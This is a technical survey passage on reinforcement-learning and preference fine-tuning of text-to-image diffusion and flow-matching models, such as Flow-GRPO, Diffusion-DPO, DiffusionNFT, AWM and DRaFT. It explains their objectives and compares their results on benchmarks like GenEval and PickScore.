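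The two methods differ mostly in scope. Fan and colleagues mainly trained a separate model for each prompt with DPOK, while Black and colleagues used DDPO to train one model on up to 398 prompts at once. DPOK also adds a KL penalty to the reward, which DDPO's objective does not include. To score how well an image fits its prompt without collecting human labels, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the image, then used a text-similarity measure to compare the description with the prompt. This rewards a prompt's details only to the extent that LLaVA can detect and describe them.

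Fan and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the optimum of the online objective may lie far from the images the base model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own samples is confined to those images. They are right about the objective, but to move toward that optimum, the model must still happen to generate a better image before an update can reinforce it. Online training helps because each update shifts the distribution, so images that were once too rare to appear in a batch may appear in later ones.

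### Group comparisons in Flow-GRPO

By 2025, most leading open image models used flow matching, and language-model developers had adopted group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to flow-matching models in Flow-GRPO, which became the reference point for most later work.

PPO usually trains a second network, called a critic or value network, to predict the reward that counts as average in a given state. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images, 24 in Flow-GRPO, and the group supplies its own average. The advantage of image $i$ with reward $R_i$ is

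$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

This saves the memory a critic would need. It also gives the better images for a prompt a positive advantage even when scores for that prompt are generally low. Suppose a group has only four images for a prompt asking for four wolves, and the images show four, four, three and two wolves. Under the partial-credit rule for counting, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and their advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The image with three wolves is nearly right, but the update makes it less likely because its reward is below the group's average. It would have had a positive advantage if the other images had shown only one or two wolves.

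The full objective averages the clipped term over all images and all $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The last term is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. Every step of an image has the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, whatever that step contributed.

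The model learns nothing from a group of images that all score the same, because every reward then equals the mean. This often happens with hard prompts. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which failed every attempt at nearly a third of GenEval's position prompts in Zhang and Liu's test. With a strict pass-or-fail reward, a group of 24 images for one of those prompts would usually contain only failures. Partial credit helps somewhat, since an image that contains both objects in the wrong places earns more than one with an object missing. But if every image has the objects the wrong way round, partial credit gives the model no signal about which side each belongs on, and improvement on that prompt has to come from training on other prompts.

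Liu and colleagues chose their training prompts to target the base model's weaknesses. For every seven prompts about position, they used five about counting, three about attribute binding, one about colour and one about two objects, with none about single objects. They generated the prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed those that also appear in the test, including versions with the two objects swapped. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) on 24 GPUs. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, though GenEval's checker also supplied the training reward.

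### Making a deterministic sampler random

None of this works with the sampler that flow models normally use, because it is deterministic. A finished image still has a well-defined probability, but Liu and colleagues point out that computing it requires estimating how the flow stretches and squeezes the space around each point, which takes a lot of computation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on online training of flow models as a search for ways around this difficulty. A deterministic sampler also limits exploration, since images for a prompt would differ only through their seeds.

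Simply adding noise at each step would spoil the images, because the network has learned to handle a particular amount of noise at each time. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a random process whose noisy images have the same distribution at every time as those of the deterministic one. Let $p_t$ be that distribution, $v$ the velocity, $f$ the average motion of the random process and $\sigma_t$ the strength of its noise. The two processes change the distribution according to

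$$\partial_t p_t = -\nabla\cdot(v\,p_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \partial_t p_t = -\nabla\cdot(f\,p_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^2 p_t$$

The last term describes how noise spreads out the distribution. Since $\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla\cdot(p_t \nabla\log p_t)$, the two equations agree if $f = v + \frac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$. The correction pulls images towards regions where noisy images are common, by just enough to cancel the spreading. This rule applies when going from image to noise, and the correction changes sign for generation, which runs the other way.

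The gradient $\nabla \log p_t$ looks like something new to learn, but the trained network already provides it. In a straight-line mix of picture and noise it equals $-\hat{x}_1/t$, where $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's estimate of the pure noise in the mixture. Putting this in gives the update rule of Flow-GRPO:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\left(v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\right) + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

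Time runs from 1 down to 0, so $\Delta t$ is negative. The sampler follows the velocity as before, but it also removes some extra estimated noise and adds fresh noise in its place. Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and spread, which is enough to compute the ratio $\rho_t$, and the base model needs no retraining. The random sampler produces exactly the same distribution of images as the deterministic one only for infinitely small steps, but with 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not see a difference between their images.

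They set the noise strength to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which decreases during generation. With their choice of $a = 0.7$, it falls from 2.1 at $t = 0.9$ to 0.23 at $t = 0.1$. In training to write text on signs, $a = 0.1$ gave too little exploration and slow progress. Raising $a$ up to 0.7 sped up progress, but raising it to 1.0 did not help further. Much more noise than that degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

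Liu and colleagues also found that training images don't need to look good. They used 10 denoising steps to generate images for training and 40 to generate images with the finished model. Ten random steps cause visible colour drift and blurred detail, but these flaws affect all 24 images in a group alike, and the advantage depends only on how the images compare with each other. On all three of their tasks, the shorter schedule made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Using five steps was not consistently faster than using ten and sometimes slowed training down.

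### One reward for every step

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers had built on Flow-GRPO by early 2026. The survey groups the improvements by the weakness they address. One of the most studied weaknesses is that Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same credit.

Some sampling steps affect the finished image's score much more than others. He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, ran the sampler deterministically except for a single random step, and measured how much the PickScore of the finished images varied. Over 200 prompts with 24 images each, noise in the first three steps changed the score most, and noise in the last few hardly changed it. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that, with filtered images, fine-tuning the early steps worked much better than fine-tuning the late ones.

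Flow-GRPO's gradient has the opposite emphasis, because its factor $\epsilon/\sigma_t$ is largest where the noise is smallest. As He and colleagues show, combining all the terms gives each step a weight proportional to $\sqrt{|\Delta t|\,(1-t)/t}$. With equal step sizes, a step at $t = 0.1$ therefore counts nine times as much as one at $t = 0.9$, although it can change little more than fine detail. They correct this by multiplying each step's term by its noise level, $\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}$, which makes the weight proportional to the step size alone.

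TempFlow-GRPO also changes how the model explores. The sampler runs deterministically to a chosen step, adds different random noise there to create several branches, and finishes each branch deterministically. Any difference in reward between the branches must then come from the noise at that one step. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) relates this to "vine sampling", an older reinforcement learning technique that also restarts from an intermediate state and compares the outcomes. He and colleagues use four seeds with six branches each, which keeps the group at 24 images. They compare images only with others from the same seed, so that a favorable seed doesn't make all its branches look good.

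The method reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 2,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed about 5,600. Reweighting, the simplest change, contributed most. After 1,200 steps, it alone had raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about five points and comparison within seeds about two. Training steps with branches require extra sampling, so comparing step counts somewhat overstates the method's advantage, but it was also ahead per GPU hour in the PickScore runs.

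Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, give each step a reward of its own. From every intermediate image $x_t$ they let the deterministic sampler run to the end and score the result, which gives a reward $R_t$ for that point on the path. A step's reward is the gain it brings:

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$$

If the final picture would have had three wolves before a step and four after it, that step gets the credit. The gains along the path add up to the final reward minus the reward for the deterministic sampler's picture from the same seed, so the effect of a lucky or unlucky seed cancels out here too. The advantage then compares the gains at the same step across the group.

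These step rewards also showed that, at $a = 0.7$, nearly all the sampled paths lost reward at one of the late steps. The noise there almost always made the image worse, so the update had almost no good examples to reinforce. Deng and colleagues replaced the single noise level with one for each step. Their procedure raises a step's noise level slightly while gains and losses in reward are roughly balanced and lowers it when they are not.

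With PickScore as the reward, DenseGRPO reached 24.64 on test prompts, against 23.31 for Flow-GRPO and 21.72 for the base model. Training optimized this same score, so the gain shows better optimization but not necessarily images that people like better. To score the intermediate images, DenseGRPO finishes each one in full, which took 19 GPU hours per 20 training steps. Finishing them in a single step took only 11, but the reward model scored the resulting rough images inaccurately, and the result was worse than plain Flow-GRPO.

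### Slow sampling

Each round of training runs the network many times, both to generate the images and to recompute the probability of every step used in the update. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduces both kinds of computation. It makes only four of the 25 denoising steps random and trains on those four, while the rest are deterministic and left out of the objective. The window of random steps starts at the noisy end, where the layout forms, and moves one step towards the clean end after every 25 training iterations.

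They compare their method with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO from about the same time that trains on 14 of the 25 steps, chosen at random. On the image model FLUX.1-dev, their method cut the time per iteration from 291 seconds to about 150. The fastest version took 83 seconds, 71% less than DanceGRPO. It keeps the window at the start, then uses a faster solver that takes fewer, larger steps for the deterministic part. The faster solver works only after the window, because the noise in the random steps amplifies the solver's small errors if they come first, and the images deteriorate.

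To check whether training on fewer steps gains speed at the expense of quality, Li and colleagues also limited DanceGRPO to four random steps. DanceGRPO then took as long as MixGRPO, but its ImageReward score fell from 1.436 to 1.335, while MixGRPO scored 1.645 and the fastest version of MixGRPO scored 1.624. ImageReward was among the training rewards for these runs, so the absolute scores deserve some caution, but the comparison at equal running time is fair. It suggests that confining the noise to the steps being trained helps in itself, probably for the same reason that branching does.

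### Discarded samples

Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round, including the rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the best ones in a buffer and reuses them. The buffer holds at most one generation path per prompt, and the stored rewards shrink with age so that newer paths replace older ones more easily. When a prompt from the buffer comes up, the model generates one image fewer than usual and the stored one completes the group. This gives the model a success to learn from even when all the new images fail. The method is still mostly online, with a small offline share.

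Reused images were generated by an earlier version of the model, so the update has to correct for the difference. One way is to put the earlier model in the denominator of the ratio $\rho_t$, but clipping then limits the distance from a model many rounds back instead of the size of a single update. With this change, more than 40% of the reused samples were clipped and contributed nothing to the update. Zhang and colleagues keep the ratio unchanged and multiply the objective for the whole path by a separate factor, the probability of the path under the model at the start of the round divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This reduced the clipped share to 11.8%.

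The late steps cause another problem because their distributions are so narrow. Suppose training has shifted the mean of one value in the image by 0.01, and the stored sample lies at the old mean. The sample's probability density hardly changes if the spread is 0.1, but it drops by a factor of more than 200,000 if the spread is 0.002, and such factors multiply over all the values and steps. OP-GRPO therefore leaves out the final steps of reused paths. It matched Flow-GRPO's final performance with an average of 34.2% of the training steps across image and video tasks. Other methods, such as DiffusionNFT and AWM, avoid these unstable ratios by not using step probabilities.

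## Preference training and other methods that lie between the two

Several methods lie between imitating stored images and running a policy gradient on new ones. Offline preference training uses stored images to move the model toward preferred images and away from rejected ones. Repeated reward-weighted regression only imitates images, but the current model keeps generating new ones to imitate. DiffusionNFT and AWM apply a supervised-style loss to newly generated images and also push the model away from the bad ones. ReFL and DRaFT train the model by differentiating the reward itself.

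### Stored pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a method for language models, and Diffusion-DPO adapts it to image models. Diffusion-DPO needs two images for the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. A common training set is Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user choices used to train PickScore. The images in Pick-a-Pic came from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, according to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024). The model being trained therefore often generated neither image in a pair.

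DPO has the same goal as much online reinforcement learning, a high average reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, set out how the loss follows from this goal. The best possible model for a given reward makes each image likelier or less likely than a reference model does, by a factor that depends on the reward. Solving for the reward gives, in simplified form,

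$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the base model, and $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt. Any fine-tuned model therefore defines an implicit reward, which is high for images that the model makes much more likely than the reference does. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with a loss that compares the scores of a better and a worse image. DPO uses the same loss, with the implicit reward as the score. $Z(c)$ cancels because both images have the same prompt, and DPO needs no separate reward model.

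The probabilities are intractable, so the denoising error stands in for them. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the amount by which the trained model denoises an image better than the reference does:

$$g_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss for a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$ is then

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, T\, \omega_t\,\big[g_\theta(x^+) - g_\theta(x^-)\big]\Big)\right]$$

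where $T$ is the number of denoising steps and $\omega_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. At the start the two models are identical, both $g$ terms are zero, and $\sigma$ gives a probability of one half. Training lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one. As the difference grows, $\sigma$ approaches 1 and the pair loses its influence. With a large $\beta$ this happens after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

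The loss depends only on the difference between the term for the preferred image and the term for the rejected one. If training raises the model's error by 1 on the preferred image and by 3 on the rejected one, the loss falls even though the model has become worse at denoising both. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee that preferred images become more likely.

A preference also carries little information about what made one image better. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the two images usually differ a lot, mainly in layout, which makes it hard to learn from differences in detail. Diffusion-DPO nevertheless applies the preference between the finished images to every denoising step. Flow-GRPO has the same weakness, but it can compare 24 images per prompt.

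*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tested Diffusion-DPO with human voters. They added LoRA weights to two base models and trained them for 4,000 iterations on the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 on the 8-billion-parameter model. About three people then voted on each comparison, across 128 prompts. The developers concluded that DPO tunes both models effectively for human preference, and found that the new images were generally more pleasing and the text in them was better spelled. A study of this size can detect a clear overall preference but can't show which kinds of prompt improved.

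### Fresh pairs

Stored pairs become less useful as training proceeds. *SAIL* (2026) describes a growing gap between the model's current images and the fixed data it learns from. If the model has stopped drawing five-legged wolves, more pairs that reject them teach it little, and the stored data may contain no examples of its new mistakes.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the training data with newly generated pairs. The current model generates two or more images for a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model trains on the new pair. People are too slow for this, so the judge is usually a program. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (2025) lists pre-trained reward models, language models and the trained model itself as possible judges. The trained model can be the judge because every DPO model defines an implicit reward. This saves labelling, but the model may well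 reinforce its own mistakes.

Hu and colleagues go further with Diff.-NPO, which in each round compares the trained model with both the frozen reference and the model from the previous round. A setting between 0 and 1 divides the weight between them. At 1 the loss is ordinary DPO on fresh pairs, and at 0 the model is compared only with its previous version. Staying close to the previous model stabilises training, and staying close to the reference limits reward hacking.

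They also object to DPO's assumption that every image has a single score and that the difference between two images' scores determines which image people prefer. If people prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits those preferences. Their theory avoids the assumption, and they report better results than existing preference methods on several metrics. But the loss they train with has almost the same form as DPO's, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from dropping the assumption and how much from fresh pairs.

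The choice between stored and fresh data also depends on the data and scoring methods a developer has. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests DPO-style training when a large, high-quality set of preferences exists, and online methods when preferences are scarce but the developer can score new images.

### Repeated imitation

Black and colleagues turned the single-round reward-weighted regression of Lee and colleagues into a loop. The current model generates images, the reward sets their weights, the model trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss, and the loop starts again. Black and colleagues tried two weights:

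$$w = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(\beta\, r(x_0,c)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(x_0,c) \ge C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour high rewards. The threshold $C$ turns the method into repeated filtering. Both cases use a supervised loss on online data.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* says that weighting the denoising loss by reward optimizes the expected reward only "very approximately", because the method combines two approximations. First, even if training could use the exact log-probability of each image, exponential weights would only approximately maximize the reward within a limit on the KL distance from the model that generated the images. Second, the denoising loss is only a bound on the log-probability, so doubling an image's weight in the loss has an unknown effect on its probability.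 DDPO avoids the second approximation by using the exact probability of each denoising step. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with file size and aesthetic scores as rewards, exponential weights and a simple reward cutoff performed about equally well, and DDPO did clearly better than either for the same number of reward evaluations.

Repetition also changes what the method aims at. If the network fitted its weighted images perfectly each time, $k$ rounds would give

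$$p_k(x \mid c) \propto w(x,c)^k\, p_0(x \mid c)$$

In the earlier wolf example, one round raised the success rate from one third to two thirds. If every right image has a weight of 0.8 and every wrong one 0.2, a second round would raise it to 89% and a third to 97%. Each round also moves the distribution further from the base model. With exponential weights, $k$ rounds ideally give the same result as one round with $\beta$ multiplied by $k$, which corresponds to a KL penalty $k$ times weaker.

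Real networks do not fit their training data perfectly, and a model that trains on its own images learns from their flaws as well as their strengths. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, which repeatedly generates images and fine-tunes on those with the highest reward, using ImageReward as the score. People compared its images with those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 466 prompts from real users. RAFT won 49.9% of the comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three, even though it trained on new images each round. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and the limited quality of the generated dataset.

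### Supervised losses that also push away

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, keep the flow-matching loss and add a way to learn from bad images. For each prompt the model generates a group of images. A formula converts each image's score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. The method treats $r$ as the probability that the image is good, and minimises

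$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\|v^+ - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the generated image and $x_1$ is fresh noise. The velocities $v^+$ and $v^-$ do not come from two networks. Let $u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ be the change that training has made to the velocity of the model that generated the images. Then

$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta u \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta u$$

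where $\beta$ now controls the size of the change. A good image trains $v^+$ to imitate it, which moves the network towards the image. A bad image trains $v^-$ to imitate it, and because $v^-$ changes in the opposite direction, the network moves away. Both terms are squared errors with positive weights, so the loss cannot fall without limit, as a plain negative weight on an error would allow.

This update needs only finished images and their scores, so the sampler can be deterministic, and training does not have to store the sampling steps or compute their probabilities. It also drops classifier-free guidance, the common practice of running the network with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. Before training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a GenEval score of 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. DiffusionNFT raised the score to 0.98 without guidance in about 1,000 iterations,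 while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95 with guidance. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in running time across four tasks.

The negative term, which pushes the model away from bad images, was essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, rewards collapsed almost at once. A running average of past versions of the trained model generates the images, so more averaging makes them less fresh. With no averaging, training started fast and then collapsed, while very heavy averaging, which is nearly offline, made it stable but impractically slow. The best results came from starting with little averaging and increasing it.

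*DiffusionART* (October 2026) instead attributes the stability to averaging pulling the model back towards its earlier versions, not to the use of older images. Its alternative method combines the rewards of a prompt's images into one shared direction of improvement and adds a second, corrective update, so that developers don't have to tune the averaging. On a video model, the method reached DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward with about a twelfth of the GPU hours.

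*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM; Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the policy gradient for training the network on noisy targets. In a random denoising step, the sampler moves from $x_t$ to a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-\Delta t}$. The step's log-probability is, up to a constant and a scale factor, minus the squared distance between $x_{t-\Delta t}$ and the mean that the network predicted. Making the step more likely therefore trains the network to predict $x_{t-\Delta t}$, which still contains noise. The paper proves that, apart from errors due to finite step size, this is equivalent to the usual denoising objective with a noisy image as the target instead of a clean one.

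Both targets lead to the same best network on average, but the noisy one varies more. Halfway through generation, at $t=0.5$, the clean target has a variance of 4 for each value in the image. By Xue and colleagues' formula, the noisy target has a variance of 7.2 with sampler steps of 0.1 and 12.1 with steps of 0.05, so finer sampling makes each training signal noisier. They tested the argument by training small image models from scratch, and noisy targets gave consistently worse FID. This supports the claim about variance, although reinforcement learning has other sources of noise, such as the small number of images in each group.

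AWM therefore adds new noise to the finished image and uses the pre-training loss, multiplied by the advantage $A$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A(x_0,c)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,c,t) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2\,\right] + \text{KL penalty}$$

This is the loss of reward-weighted regression, except that the weight can be negative. Xue and colleagues report large savings in GPU hours over Flow-GRPO:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
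|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 16.5 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, written text | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.92 in 22 hours | 19.1 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours | 34.7 times |
| FLUX.1-dev, written text | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours | 8.5 times |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours | 6.8 times |

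Elsewhere the same paper gives the GenEval speed-up as 8 times, so the exact figure is uncertain. Besides its cleaner target, AWM also differs in training without guidance, which saves a run of the network at every step on Stable Diffusion. FLUX.1-dev doesn't need that extra run, which may partly explain why the speed-ups there are smaller.

AWM uses the same approximation of the log-probability that Black and colleagues criticised, so the approximation doesn't by itself make a method fail. Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy (2026), in *V-GRPO*, investigated why earlier attempts to use it had failed. The denoising error depends heavily on the noise level, so when images in a group get different noise levels, their errors differ for reasons unrelated to the images. Wang and colleagues used the same noise levels and the same noise for every image in a group, and spread the levels evenly over the schedule.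 These changes and a rescaling of the loss cut the relative variation of the errors within a group from 0.170 to 0.038.

Training was unstable without these changes, but with them V-GRPO roughly matched DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 580 update steps instead of 1,700. Its GenEval score was slightly lower, 0.91 against 0.94. On FLUX.1-dev, it reached MixGRPO's average reward in half as many iterations. A supervised-style loss can therefore compete with a policy gradient if the images are newly generated, bad images count against the model, and the noise in the loss is controlled.

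### Gradients from the reward model

ImageReward, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor are neural networks, so it is possible to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Since the sampler is also a chain of network runs, the calculation can continue back to the image model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

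Training with the derivative of the reward requires neither example images nor a policy gradient. The model generates its own images, and the derivative directly gives the direction in which to improve them, even with a single image and a deterministic sampler.

Xu and colleagues applied the approach to text-to-image training and called it reward feedback learning (ReFL). They avoided differentiating through the whole chain by scoring images before they were finished. In a 40-step process, they had the network predict the clean image from each intermediate one. ImageReward gave all predictions low scores during the first 15 steps, and its scores generally separated good images from bad ones after step 30. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the clean image, and differentiates its score through that one prediction.

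In practice, ReFL alternates the reward update with ordinary training on a dataset of 625,000 web images to prevent rapid overfitting. In the human evaluation that included RAFT, ReFL won 58.8% of comparisons with the original model, the highest rate of the methods tested.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that differentiating all 50 steps is possible. To save memory, its method, DRaFT, trains only LoRA weights and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. But the gradients exploded as they passed through more steps, and performance fell beyond about ten. Differentiating only the last step gave the best reward for the computing time. A refinement adds new noise to the finished image twice and averages the resulting gradients, which doubled efficiency for about 10% more computation. Clark and colleagues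 report that DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

This result contradicts an earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that training on the last step alone was very unstable. Clark and colleagues trained only LoRA weights, which may have helped, but neither paper isolates the cause of the difference.

Training on the last step can also affect the early steps, which settle the layout, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues found that the trained weights also changed images when used early in sampling. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", a model trained on a mixture of rewards drew the scene correctly almost every time, while the original model did so less than half the time. Zheng and colleagues still regard the restriction to late steps as a basic limit of the approach, and it probably makes counts and positions harder to teach than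 style.

Counts are also a problem, because the number of detected boxes has no useful gradient. For simpler goals, Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores instead. They trained one model to leave people out of pictures of a farmers' market and another to add strawberries to a bowl of fruit. Confidence scores can be used to reward more strawberries, but rewarding exactly three would require a smooth measure of the count.

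Training with a direct gradient also quickly leads a model to exploit weaknesses in the reward. Clark and colleagues trained a model to draw animals such as a mouse so that an image classifier would label them as cats. The animals kept their shapes and took on cat-like textures, which was enough to change the label. When a model was trained on aesthetic scores, its images improved at first, but it eventually drew nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

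### The methods in the table

The two-question table needs another column for ReFL and DRaFT, because they neither imitate images nor compare good ones with bad ones. The boundary between the rows is gradual, since DiffusionNFT moves towards the offline row as its averaging becomes heavier. ReFL also includes some offline imitation of web images.

| | Imitation | Push and pull | Gradient of the reward |
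|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Ordinary SFT; one round of reward-weighted regression | Diffusion-DPO | |
| **Online** | Repeated reward-weighted regression; RAFT | Online DPO; Diff.-NPO; DiffusionNFT; AWM; V-GRPO; policy gradients such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO | ReFL; DRaFT |

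## Comparisons of the two under the same reward

Suppose a model draws four images for the prompt "four wolves", and they show four, three, two and three wolves. Under the partial-credit rule for counting, the images score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. All the main methods can train on these images and scores, but they use them differently:

| | 4 wolves | 3 wolves | 2 wolves | 3 wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
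| Reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-n SFT | imitate | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Linear reward weighting | weight 1 | weight 0.75 | weight 0.5 | weight 0.75 |
| DPO | preferred | ignore | rejected | ignore |
| GRPO (advantage) | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

Best-of-n SFT trains only on the correct image. Linear reward weighting also trains the model to imitate the two-wolf image, at half the weight of the correct one. Even a network that fitted these weights perfectly would raise its average reward only from 0.75 to 0.79. DPO makes the correct image more likely relative to the two-wolf image. GRPO makes the correct image more likely and the two-wolf image less likely, and does not use the other two. DPO and GRPO learn from the same two images here, but in a group of 24, DPO would still use only two, while GRPO would use every image whose reward differed from the mean.

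The four images could have come from the base model before training or from the current model just before the update. Comparisons of offline SFT with online RL usually change both where the images come from and how the model is updated.

### Why online training might win

Fan and colleagues gave three reasons for expecting online RL to beat SFT that uses the base model's samples, even when both methods use the same reward.

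In practice, the two methods differ in how often they encounter images that the base model rarely draws. The claim that only online RL can aim at images the base model never draws is too strong, because a sampler with Gaussian noise gives every possible image some probability, however small. Suppose the base model gets a prompt right once in 100,000 attempts. A stored set of 20,000 of its images would contain 0.2 correct ones on average. If online training on nearly right images made correct ones ten times as common after the first 10,000, the same number of images would contain 1.1 correct ones on average.

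Black and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.4 never drew "a dolphin riding a bike" correctly, yet DDPO training improved the results for such prompts. They attribute this to transfer from other prompts, because this prompt alone would have given no useful reward signal. But SFT also transfers between prompts, and they did not train a reward-weighted model on the same prompts. Online RL can therefore improve results for prompts where the base model always fails, but it is unclear whether SFT could have done the same.

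Another reason is the KL penalty for departing from the base model. Online training computes it on the images the model currently makes, but offline training can use only the stored images. In its simplest form, the offline penalty adds a constant to every image's weight. With a constant of 2, one of the values Fan and colleagues tried, the four wolf images would have weights of 3, 2.75, 2.5 and 2.75, so the model would imitate good and bad images almost equally.

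The remaining reason is that online training applies the reward model to new images. SFT applies it only to images from the base model, so it gets no information about the images the model starts to make later. Scoring new images helps as long as the reward model judges them well. If it judges them badly, online training will reinforce its errors, while SFT on stored images has fewer chances to do so.

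All three reasons concern where the images come from. The other main difference between the methods is that a policy gradient, unlike SFT, also pushes the model away from bad images, but none of the reasons depends on this.

### Four prompts, one at a time

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on four prompts: "A green colored rabbit" for colour, "Four wolves in the park" for count, "A cat and a dog" for composition and "A dog on the moon" for location. The reward was ImageReward. SFT used 20,000 images from the base model, and online RL generated 20,000 of its own. Both methods trained only LoRA weights and used a KL penalty.

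The SFT model processed more training samples in total than the online model, with 8,000 updates on batches of 128 compared with 10,000 on batches of 32. Fan and colleagues also tried four learning rates and four penalty strengths for SFT.

Both methods improved on the base model. They added missing wolves, put a dog on the moon where the base model had drawn an astronaut, and stopped coloring the background green instead of the rabbit. Both also did better than the base model on several related prompts unseen in training, such as "Four birds in the park". But online RL reached a higher average ImageReward than SFT on all four training prompts. SFT images were often oversaturated, and on some prompts an aesthetic predictor scored them below the base model's.

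Eight people then compared 160 images from each model. They saw unlabelled sets of four images from each model, made from the same seeds, and chose which set matched the prompt better and which had better image quality. They preferred the online RL images on both. This is better evidence than the ImageReward scores, because both models were trained on ImageReward.

Fan and colleagues' choice of KL penalty put SFT at a disadvantage on the reward. For SFT, they used the form that best preserved image quality, but at high strengths it lowered ImageReward considerably. SFT also did worse than RL on image quality, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the whole result. On the rabbit prompt, where they tested the settings most thoroughly, they found it hard to get both a high ImageReward and a high aesthetic score from SFT.

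The outcome also depends on which version of online RL is used. When Fan and colleagues subtracted a learned prediction of the reward, which makes the gradient less noisy, the ImageReward score for "A dog on the moon" rose from 0.86 to 1.51. Black and colleagues got higher scores with DDPO than DPOK did on the same four prompts, using one model for all four and no KL penalty. This was not a controlled test of the penalty, because they compared their results with DPOK's published numbers and used a learning rate 30 times as high, but it shows that online RL can reach a high reward without a KL penalty. On the wolves prompt, however, the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

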